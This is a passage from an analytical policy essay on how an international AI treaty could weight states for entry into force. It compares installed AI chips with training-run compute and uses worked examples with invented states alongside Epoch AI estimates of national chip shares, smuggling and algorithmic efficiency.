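If the treaty sets one reference date for every state's figures, the legal shares stay fixed however long ratification takes, while the real shares change. A quantity is stable if the legal shares are still roughly accurate when the last ratifications arrive.

Fast growth is a problem only when it is uneven, because shares stay the same if every state's figure grows at the same rate. Suppose that Borvia's holding of quantity A doubles each year while every other state's grows by half. After two years Borvia has 43 per cent of the total and Arland 36 per cent. With a 60 per cent threshold, Arland still has a veto under the old table and the treaty can enter into force without Borvia, even though Borvia's absence would by then do the most damage.

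AI capacity can change in the time a treaty takes to enter into force. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses how long a state outside an agreement would need to catch up, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Even the Paris Agreement took eleven months from adoption to entry into force.

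### Measurability and the indispensable state

How accurate the figures must be depends on where they change the outcome. A state is indispensable when its share *s* is larger than 1 − *q*, because the other states' combined share, 1 − *s*, is then below the threshold *q*. If state *r* refuses for good, the rule becomes stricter for the remaining states, and any of them with a share above 1 − *q* − *s*ᵣ becomes indispensable. Russia acquired its veto over Kyoto in this way.

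Figures for AI will be imprecise, which matters because the dividing line is sharp. Suppose a new survey finds 380 units of some quantity in Arland and 620 in all other states. Arland's share is then 38 per cent, just below the 40 per cent line that a 60 per cent threshold creates. The table shows how errors in the survey would affect the result.

| Error in the survey | Arland's true figure | True figure elsewhere | Arland's true share | Indispensable? |
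|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 620 | 38.0% | No |
| Missed 40 units in Arland | 420 | 620 | 40.4% | Yes |
| Counted 60 units twice elsewhere | 380 | 560 | 40.4% | Yes |
| True figures 10% higher everywhere | 418 | 682 | 38.0% | No |

The two harmful errors are small, and one of them is not in Arland's own figure. The error in the last row is larger in total, but it cancels out because a share is a ratio. Surveyors can therefore tolerate a method that undercounts every state by the same proportion much better than one that works well in open countries but badly in secretive ones.

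If the relative error in a state's own figure is *e*, its share *s* moves by roughly *s*(1 − *s*)*e*. The measurement is good enough when this is smaller than the distance from *s* to 1 − *q*. For Arland, at 38 per cent, the error can be up to about 9 per cent. An estimate too rough for Arland may still be adequate for a state measured at 25 per cent, whose true figure would have to be more than twice the recorded one before it became indispensable.

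Drafters can choose *q* so that no state's share is close to the size that would give it a veto. With *q* at 50 per cent, Arland would be 12 points away from one. However, *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) reports that, with weights held fixed, a voter's power seems to depend on the threshold in a highly erratic way, so a change that makes Arland's position clear may make another state's uncertain. Measurement error also affects the running total of ratifiers' shares, so ratifiers with a measured 61 per cent may really hold 59.

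An agreed table like the Paris one would settle which numbers count legally but would not correct them, and a mistake in it could give the wrong government the veto for decades.

Finke proposes four criteria for a related clause, the one that sets when an AI agreement would loosen its limits. In descending order of importance, they are accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Precedent doesn't help choose among the AI-related quantities, since no treaty has used any of them as a weight. Verifiability should probably rank higher for an entry-into-force clause, because a treaty's inspectors don't start work until the treaty is in force. Until then, states have to agree on the table of weights using what they can already observe or are willing to tell each other.

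### Acceptability

A government has to be willing to disclose the figure used as its weight and to accept the rank that figure produces. Disclosure is hardest when the figure reveals military capacity or a company's plans. A high rank is awkward because a state with a large share holds a veto and also takes the blame if the treaty fails.

A worldwide survey of climate delegates, analysed in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2015), suggests that governments work out how a threshold would affect them. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power favoured large membership requirements, while those from industrialised countries preferred a small club of the largest emitters. Like Cestria in the example, delegates from countries in transition wanted emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to start without their signature, so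 they apparently valued the freedom to stay out more than a veto.

States can disagree as much about which quantity to use as about the level of the threshold. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules in International Climate Negotiations*, asked delegates about rules for sharing costs. Delegates were split over using current emissions, with the long-standing division between industrialised and developing countries and signs of a further one between developing and emerging countries. Their views on using ability to pay were closer together. Cost-sharing differs from entry into force, but a similar dispute is likely whenever a quantity makes some states look responsible for a problem.

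Acceptability can also conflict with relevance. *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints*, by Macé and Treibich, studies voting in international unions that states join voluntarily. Efficiency calls for weighting each state in proportion to its stake. But to keep every state in, the union has to give extra weight to those with the least reason to participate, and if it can't enforce its decisions, it may have to give some of them a veto. An AI treaty has a similar problem with a reluctant major power. A weight that exaggerates that state's importance might reassure it that the treaty won't enter into force without it, but it would also let that state hold up everyone else.

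### Inflating, hiding and moving

Once a number decides who holds a veto, people will try to change the number. Finke similarly argues that if an agreement sets conditions for loosening its limits, companies with money at stake would work to satisfy those conditions whatever their purpose, and opponents might spend resources to keep the limits in place.

In the survey of Arland, the state needs 34 more units to pass 40 per cent and gain the veto by building, because new units also raise the world total. Moving existing units from another state leaves the total unchanged, so it takes only 21. Arland could also gain the veto without doing anything if other states hid 51 of their units. Relocation requires the fewest units in this example, and it is easier still when a company can do it by changing a registration, as shipowners do.

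Whether a government overstates or understates its figure depends on what else the figure controls. If it affects only entry into force, a state will overstate it to gain a veto or understate it to avoid blame. If the figure also sets the state's dues or inspections, understating becomes more attractive, as with the cargo reports that governments failed to send under the HNS Convention.

If the reference date has already passed, as in the Montreal Protocol, states can't increase their weight by building or moving machines. They can still report false figures, or argue over which machines count and which state they belong to. A future date leaves all these methods open. The worst is acquiring more of what the treaty is meant to limit, which increases the danger even though the state reports its figure accurately.

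## Should states be weighted by the AI chips installed in them?

Weighting states by the AI chips installed in them is appealing because nobody can train or run advanced AI on a large scale without chips. Although chips are physical objects, a treaty would have to settle several questions before anyone could count them: which chips qualify, how to add up different kinds, and which state to credit when a chip is located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third.

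### Adding up unlike chips

The fullest public count of AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. It covers processors from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese designer. If a treaty's count left out a national designer, the state whose companies buy from it would have a lower weight.

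To convert different chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch compares their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic:

$$H = \sum_k n_k \, \frac{p_k}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips of type *k*, and *p* is the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Huawei's chips are slower than the H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2025, equivalent to some 460,000 H100s, and 200,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to only 70,000 H100s.

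The MIRI draft treaty measures the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic instead. The choice usually makes no difference, because a chip's speed tends to double when the numbers it handles are half as long. Relying on this is less safe for Chinese chips. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, and no 8-bit figure has been published for the 910C, so You et al. assume that it is about double the 16-bit one.

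Peak speed is only a rough guide to a chip's practical performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index, from November 2026, that also includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The newest chips presumably explain much of the difference, so a treaty that used the index would favour states that had bought chips recently.

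Installed chips are also a narrower category than sold chips. Epoch AI counts chips roughly when the seller delivers them, sometimes to a company that only assembles servers, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were working by then, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. A delay that is the same everywhere wouldn't change states' shares, but a state with chips in warehouses waiting for electricity would lose weight under a strict definition of "installed".

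### Location, owner or user

Suppose an American cloud company owns a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi and rents all of it to a French developer. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. One gigawatt of similar hardware would therefore be roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.5 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. This share would count towards the United Arab Emirates' weight if the treaty assigns chips by location, the United States' if by ownership, and France's if by use.

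All three governments have some control over the site. The Emirates can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. The United States can order the cloud company to drop its customer. France can forbid its developer to train there, but the cloud company could then rent the same chips to someone else.

A real project in Abu Dhabi is nearly as complicated. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reported that OpenAI, the Emirati firm G42 and other partners planned a one-gigawatt site there. The site is in the UAE, but its main user is American. Its ownership is less clear. Epoch's survey of computing clusters lists Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, as the owner, but also quotes an announcement that G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies.

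Such ambiguity is common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria, because joint ventures and outside investors often hold part of a data centre. For a cluster in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI records a plan to lease it to Oracle, which would lease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Those companies are all American, so the chain would not change which state got the weight under a treaty. A similar chain across borders would let the companies' lawyers choose that state, much as shipowners choose where to register their ships.

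Use can change faster still. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the tenant had been foreign, that one contract would have transferred the use of 1.5 per cent of the world's end-2025 stock from one state to another without moving any chips. Chinese companies also rent computing capacity outside China, which American export rules generally allow, and Epoch's ownership figures leave out this rented capacity.

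Location is therefore the best of the three for an entry-into-force clause, because a treaty needs a government that can stop the work, and the host government can do that whoever the customer is. Location would be a weaker measure of who is developing AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of large clusters, cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are used through the cloud.

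### Three estimates of China's share

Epoch has published national figures by three different methods.

| Method | What a state gets credit for | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and production records | Chips that ended up there | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership estimates | Chips its companies own | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Cluster survey | Known large clusters there | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

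The methods agree closely about the United States, but the highest figure for China is almost three times the lowest.

The customs figures, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* announced in October 2026, come closest to measuring location. They track chips across borders and add those that China makes for itself. The ownership figures divide chip sales among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) includes Huawei chips in China's total but leaves out smuggled ones. The American figure in the table is a minimum because Epoch AI's 71 per cent covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Those companies also keep some of their chips abroad.

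The cluster survey is the weakest basis for a national share. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so its percentages are shares of the capacity the researchers found. If they found one chip in five in China but one in ten elsewhere, a true Chinese share of 8 per cent would appear as 15 per cent. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the survey's Chinese entries as a lower bound, given its limited coverage and the secrecy around Chinese computing. That is sensible for China's total capacity, but China's share could still be below 15 per cent, because the survey missed most American capacity as well.

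The three figures also have different dates, so they don't show a fall from 15 per cent to 5 and then a recovery to 10. Only a series built by one method can show a trend, and Epoch's ownership series shows China's share declining.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers bring some in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

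Epoch reached its estimate of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports allege left legal supply chains. The total is nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of them from a case in which prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch lowers this total for false or failed cases, then raises it for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second method uses the number of grey-market dealers in China and the volumes they handle, and gives about 700,000.

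The weak point is the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that investigators have found. Epoch assumes it is between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 chosen partly from figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total is eight times larger at 10 per cent than at 80. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk fall in a similar range. That agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's estimate and Epoch used it for the grey-market half of its model.

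Nvidia sold these chips, so the world total already includes them. Counting them as China's raises China's share without raising the total.

| Smuggled by end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Added to China's share | Share including smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 points | About 7% |
| 660,000 | 3.3 points | About 9% |
| 1.6 million | 8 points | About 13% |

The median brings the ownership figure close to the 10 per cent from customs records. This may be partly because Chinese customs officers record some of the traffic, as Chinese law does not forbid the sale of export-controlled chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

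Smuggling also distorts other states' figures. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Weights based on import records would still credit Malaysia with the missing chips.

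Inspection before the treaty takes effect would have to rely mostly on satellites and public documents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. The rest is at sites that are smaller, better hidden or not yet surveyed. The register of large clusters that the MIRI draft requires would come too late to help. China would also have to declare chips that reached it in breach of American law to claim its full weight.

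The figures are uncertain, but they are good enough to show who would hold a veto under a threshold of the kind that Kyoto and Paris used. The United States has more than 70 per cent of the world's chips, so no threshold above about 30 per cent could be met without it, and no plausible error changes that. China has 5 to 13 per cent, and could block a treaty alone only if the threshold were somewhere above 87 per cent. The problem with weighting states by chips is that the United States would meet a 55 per cent threshold by itself, and China's ratification would have no effect on whether the threshold was met.

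### A ranking full of unbuilt data centres

In August 2025 several newspapers reported that the United Arab Emirates had become the world's second AI power. Their source was *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the Texas company TRG Datacenters. It credited the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the Emirates with 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million, and China with 400,000, a third of India's figure. Abu Dhabi's The National reported the ranking in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025). Gulf Today's *UAE secures second place in global 2025 AI rankings* (2025) misstated the unit as "H100-equivalent megabytes".

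The Emirati figure cannot describe installed chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives Epoch's count for the whole world in January 2026, five months later, as just over 15 million. The figure is also inconsistent with the ranking's own count of about 188,000 AI chips in the Emirates. To reach that figure, each chip would have to be more than 120 times as fast as an H100, but Nvidia's GB300, one of the fastest then on sale, is about 2.5 times as fast.

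TRG took its data from Epoch AI's cluster survey, which lists both planned and existing sites. The survey has six large Emirati entries, all marked as planned.

| Planned Emirati site | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-gigawatt campus, Abu Dhabi | 20 million | 5,000 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2.5 million | 1,000 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 250,000 | 200 |
| Three G42 and Microsoft sites | 85,000 | 160 |
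| Total | 22.8 million | 6,360 |

TRG's power figure for the Emirates, 6,400 megawatts, matches. The small gap in computing capacity comes from rounding, because dividing the survey's more precise speeds by the speed of an H100 gives 23.1 million H100 equivalents. Planned sites therefore account for nearly all of the figure. Epoch calls its estimate for the largest site very rough, having based it on the stated power supply and an expected completion date of 2030.

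The total also counts some capacity more than once. Stargate UAE's one gigawatt is part of the five-gigawatt campus, and its first phase is part of that one gigawatt. The American total probably overstates capacity too, by including 20 million H100-equivalents from a rumoured Meta campus that the survey marks as unlikely.

If negotiators had copied the ranking into a treaty, the Emirates would have had nearly 60 times China's weight. Foreign ministries are unlikely to make that mistake, but the episode shows how easily an announcement can be taken as fact once it is in a table. The definition of installed stock should require working chips on a stated date, and the table should give a source for every site, so that a government can't raise its weight just by announcing chips.

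### What the chips are used for

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the working stock at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the figure to 20 to 30 per cent. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier laboratories perhaps use half of that, or about 15 per cent of the total. The remaining chips run social media recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image generators, and biology and robotics research.

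So a state can hold many chips and do little frontier work. This isn't a serious objection, because most chips can be switched to other work. Meta shifted sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, and the Colossus 1 deal turned one developer's machines over to another. Chips that now rank advertisements therefore count under the relevance test, because a state outside the treaty could use them for restricted work. They are even more relevant to a treaty that limits how widely developers can deploy a finished system, because every copy of a model needs chips to run on.

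A state's share of the world's chips is a poor measure of the danger from training, though, because a state with a tenth of the chips can train a model as dangerous as anyone's. The climate treaties don't have this problem, since a state with a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions does about a tenth of the damage.

A treaty weighted by chips could enter into force with a 90 per cent threshold, far stricter than Kyoto's or Paris's, while a state outside it held 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Running at full speed, those 2 million could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest training limit in any of the proposals mentioned earlier, in about six days. If the state could link only a quarter of them together and ran those at a third of full speed, the run would still take only ten weeks.

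A state's share of installed chips is still of some use. A state with a hundredth of the world's chips can attempt fewer large training runs than one with a tenth, has less room for failed experiments, and can't run as many copies of the resulting model. But the share would be a better guide to how fast a state outside the treaty could work than to whether it could do something dangerous. Drafters who chose installed chips could pair the share with an absolute condition, such as requiring ratification by every state with enough capacity to break the treaty's training limit within six months.

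### Fast growth and slow-moving shares

The world's stock of AI chips is growing far faster than any quantity used to weight states in earlier treaties. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives a range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's later estimate is lower, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, because it leaves out the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold.

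National shares seem to have moved much less than the world total. Epoch's estimates for the United States lie between 71 and 75 per cent across methods and dates, although the world stock tripled in 2025. The clearest change within a single series is in the share held by the five big American companies, which rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. That rise is small compared with the tripling of the total, but it would matter to a state close to a veto line.

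Shares have stayed steady because the same countries have kept buying in similar proportions, and that could change quickly. If the stock grows by a factor *g* in a year and a state takes a share *a* of the new chips, its share of the stock goes from *s* to

$$s' = \frac{s + (g-1)\,a}{g}$$

With *g* at 3, two-thirds of next year's stock will be chips that nobody has bought yet. A state that holds 10 per cent of the stock today and gets 20 per cent of the new chips will hold 16.7 per cent in a year. If it gets none of them, it will hold 3.3 per cent.

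Growth in the world's stock of AI chips also limits the share that any single project can hold. The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is supposed to hold as much capacity as companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world stock only doubles each year until the end of 2030, the campus will then hold about 3 per cent of it.

China's purchases of AI chips depend heavily on American and Chinese trade policy. The United States stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. By April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, and that Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200. If the treaty's weights used current figures, American export officials and Chinese import officials would therefore both have some control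 over China's weight.

A reference date in the past removes that control, but the table then goes out of date quickly. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, the chips counted in the table would make up little more than a third of it after eleven months, the time the Paris Agreement took to enter into force. After seven years, the time the Kyoto Protocol took, they would make up less than a thousandth.

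## Should states be weighted by the compute of their largest training runs?

Most installed AI chips never train a frontier model, so drafters could instead count the operations each state's developers used in their largest training runs. Training compute is closer than the number of installed chips to what many draft agreements restrict. But the figures come from a handful of training runs at private companies, and a single new model can change every state's share.

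### Three ways to add up training runs

A treaty could weight each state by its single largest run, the sum of all its runs above a cut-off, or the sum of its few largest runs. Suppose three of the invented states have completed the runs below, in units of 10^25 FLOP, and a company in Cestria then finishes a new run of 50 units.

| State | Completed runs | Largest run | Sum of runs of at least 10^26 FLOP | Sum of top three |
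|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 30, 20, 18, 12 | 30 | 80 | 68 |
| Borvia | 20, 9, 9 | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Cestria, before | 10, 9, 8 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| Cestria, after | 50, 10, 9, 8 | 50 | 60 | 69 |

With a 60 per cent threshold, a state needs more than 40 per cent of the total to hold a veto.

| Rule | Arland | Borvia | Cestria | Indispensable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, before | 50% | 33% | 17% | Arland |
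| Largest run, after | 30% | 20% | 50% | Cestria |
| Runs of at least 10^26, before | 73% | 18% | 9% | Arland |
| Runs of at least 10^26, after | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | Arland |
| Top three, before | 51% | 29% | 20% | Arland |
| Top three, after | 39% | 22% | 39% | None |

Arland starts with a veto whichever rule the treaty uses. After the new run, Cestria has the veto if the treaty counts only the largest run, Arland keeps it under the cut-off, and no state has one if the treaty counts the top three. If the treaty counted the top four, Arland would have a veto, with 41 per cent of the total weight.

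A state's largest run shows what its most ambitious developer can do, but not what its other developers can do. Counting every run above a cut-off gives credit for having several strong developers, but a small difference in run size can then change a state's weight sharply. Borvia's two runs of 9 units count for nothing, but if each had been 10, Borvia's total would have doubled. Counting each state's few largest runs avoids this problem, though nobody has a principled reason for choosing three rather than four.

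Under all three rules, states' shares jump. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that the compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows by a factor of four to five each year. If two states' largest runs are equal and one state then trains a model with 4.5 times as much compute, its share rises from 50 to 82 per cent, then falls back to 50 when the other catches up.

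A state can also lose weight because one of its companies is cautious. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a treaty's reference date fell within such a delay, the United States would lose weight.

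### Why compute seemed a good proxy

The best argument for this quantity is that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this by placing 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They left compute out of the calculation, so the link they then found between the two isn't built in. Capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

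$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute in FLOP, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

Shares of FLOP exaggerate differences in capability because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. With Ho and colleagues' average *k* of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points. The best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be roughly eight months behind. Under the largest-run rule, its state would get a tenth of the leader's weight. Weighting states by the logarithm of compute would overcorrect, since a state whose largest run used 10^24 FLOP would get a weight of 24 and one whose largest run used 10^26 would get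 26.

Training compute also has practical advantages. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that developers roughly decide the amount before training, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that it is comparable across organisations. They expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. Legislators already use this measure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US bills often set a high training compute threshold, and an analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53, the state's frontier AI bill, excludes models below a compute threshold. Several AI treaty proposals also cap training compute, so their drafters would need to define it anyway.

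But the requirements for a legal cut-off are less demanding than those for a weight, which has to measure how much each state matters. A cut-off only has to identify which models deserve a closer look, and regulators can correct a mistake when they examine the model.

### What the count leaves out

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors argue that the simple link between compute and capability has since weakened because some operations add much more capability than others, developers use compute in ways the usual count omits, and tools make a finished model more capable without further training.

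Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of some training operations adding more capability than others. In this stage, a model attempts problems and developers reward the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of hard science questions and 95 per cent on difficult mathematics, while GPT-4o scored 48 and 50 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent extra compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed little. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

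Data that Anthropic released in December 2026 show the same pattern. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the company's figures for pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than its o3 but scored lower after reinforcement learning, at 137 points against 149. Comparisons between the two companies are less exact because they measure loss on different text.

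A treaty could include reinforcement learning compute in the total, but the total would still count every operation equally, so a state whose developers put their compute where it helps most would have less weight than its models' capabilities would justify.

Distillation is a harder problem to fix. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student learns far more per operation than it would without the teacher. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. It was a small language model by today's standards, so the exact ratio may not hold for frontier models, but Meta also distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one.

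Suppose a model takes 30 units of compute to train in Arland, and a company in Borvia distils it into a student model using 0.9 units. Counting only the student's compute would give Borvia 3 per cent of Arland's weight for a model that may be nearly as good. If the treaty added the original model's compute to the student's, the same 30 units would count for both states, and Arland's share of the total would fall even though nothing in Arland had changed.

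Some of this copying already crosses borders without permission. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that use networks of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers, and says these campaigns have helped overseas laboratories keep pace with American ones at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but if its account is broadly right, shares of training compute understate China's capability. Anthropic also says new defences have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent, so the distortion may shrink.

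Whether some other compute is counted depends on a rule's wording. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and for Microsoft's phi-4, generating that text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU AI Act includes this compute, while President Biden's defunct executive order left it out. Neither counts the separate reward models that score a system's attempts during reinforcement learning. If two governments reported under different conventions, their shares would differ even if their developers had done identical work.

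### A sixfold gain every year

Training methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. In Ho and colleagues' equation this appears as a rise in *b*, which went up by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Over three years that comes to a factor of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years' time. A developer that kept using 10^26 FLOP would gain about 0.9 points of capability over the same period, which is most of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

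| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | FLOP then needed to match today's 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | None | 10^26 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9 times (most efficient models only) | 729 times | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 50 times (highest estimate) | 125,000 times | 8 × 10^20 |

The range is very wide because *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The highest estimates depend on the result for Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues distrust. The other two families give central estimates of four and five times a year, which still means a 64- to 125-fold fall over three years.

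A single yearly rate is also a simplification, since some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique saves 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A state with only small runs might therefore gain less than the sixfold figure suggests.

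If methods improved equally everywhere, states' shares of training compute would not change, but a fixed cut-off would still become outdated. In three years, a treaty with a cut-off of 10^26 FLOP would not count a model that matched today's best with a two-hundredth of the compute.

Unequal progress in training methods distorts shares under all three rules. Suppose Borvia's methods are a year ahead of Arland's and both states have equally capable models. Borvia's developers would have needed about a sixth of the compute, so Borvia would get about a sixth of Arland's weight. Borvia would count for less even though it would be the more dangerous state to leave outside the treaty, since it could do more with any chips it had.

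### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan's post gives a current example of this problem. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records. That figure covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 adds that many used far less, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

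Anthropic makes some of the strongest models in the world, but most of its 2026 releases would have added nothing to the American total under a rule that counted only training runs of at least 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

Anthropic's disclosure worried people who favour compute-based agreements. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for most of the proposed frameworks, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and hardware, gave a more measured reply. The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that if Fable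 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Compute still limits what a developer can do, but the amount needed for a given model falls as methods improve.

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Counting only the largest training runs leaves out most of this compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

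By a rough calculation, a single run is small beside that. A run of 10^26 FLOP would keep 9,600 H100 chips busy for a year at a third of full speed. At 2025 prices, and if a company replaces its chips every four years, the run would use up about $75 million of hardware. Electricity and buildings would add to that, but the total would probably still be around 1 per cent of one quarter's spending, which also has to cover running Claude for customers.

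The low price makes the weight easy to inflate. Cestria's run of 50 units, which moved or removed Arland's veto under two of the three rules, would use up about $375 million of hardware by the same arithmetic. A government could pay that to gain a veto over a global treaty, and the model would not have to perform well, because the rule counts operations rather than results. Setting the reference date in the past would prevent this if companies had kept reliable records of their runs.

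### Compute spent after training

A finished model can also do more when its user gives it more compute per task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect by varying how many tokens (short pieces of words) AI agents could process. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on software engineering tasks. On AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents solved around 8 per cent of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

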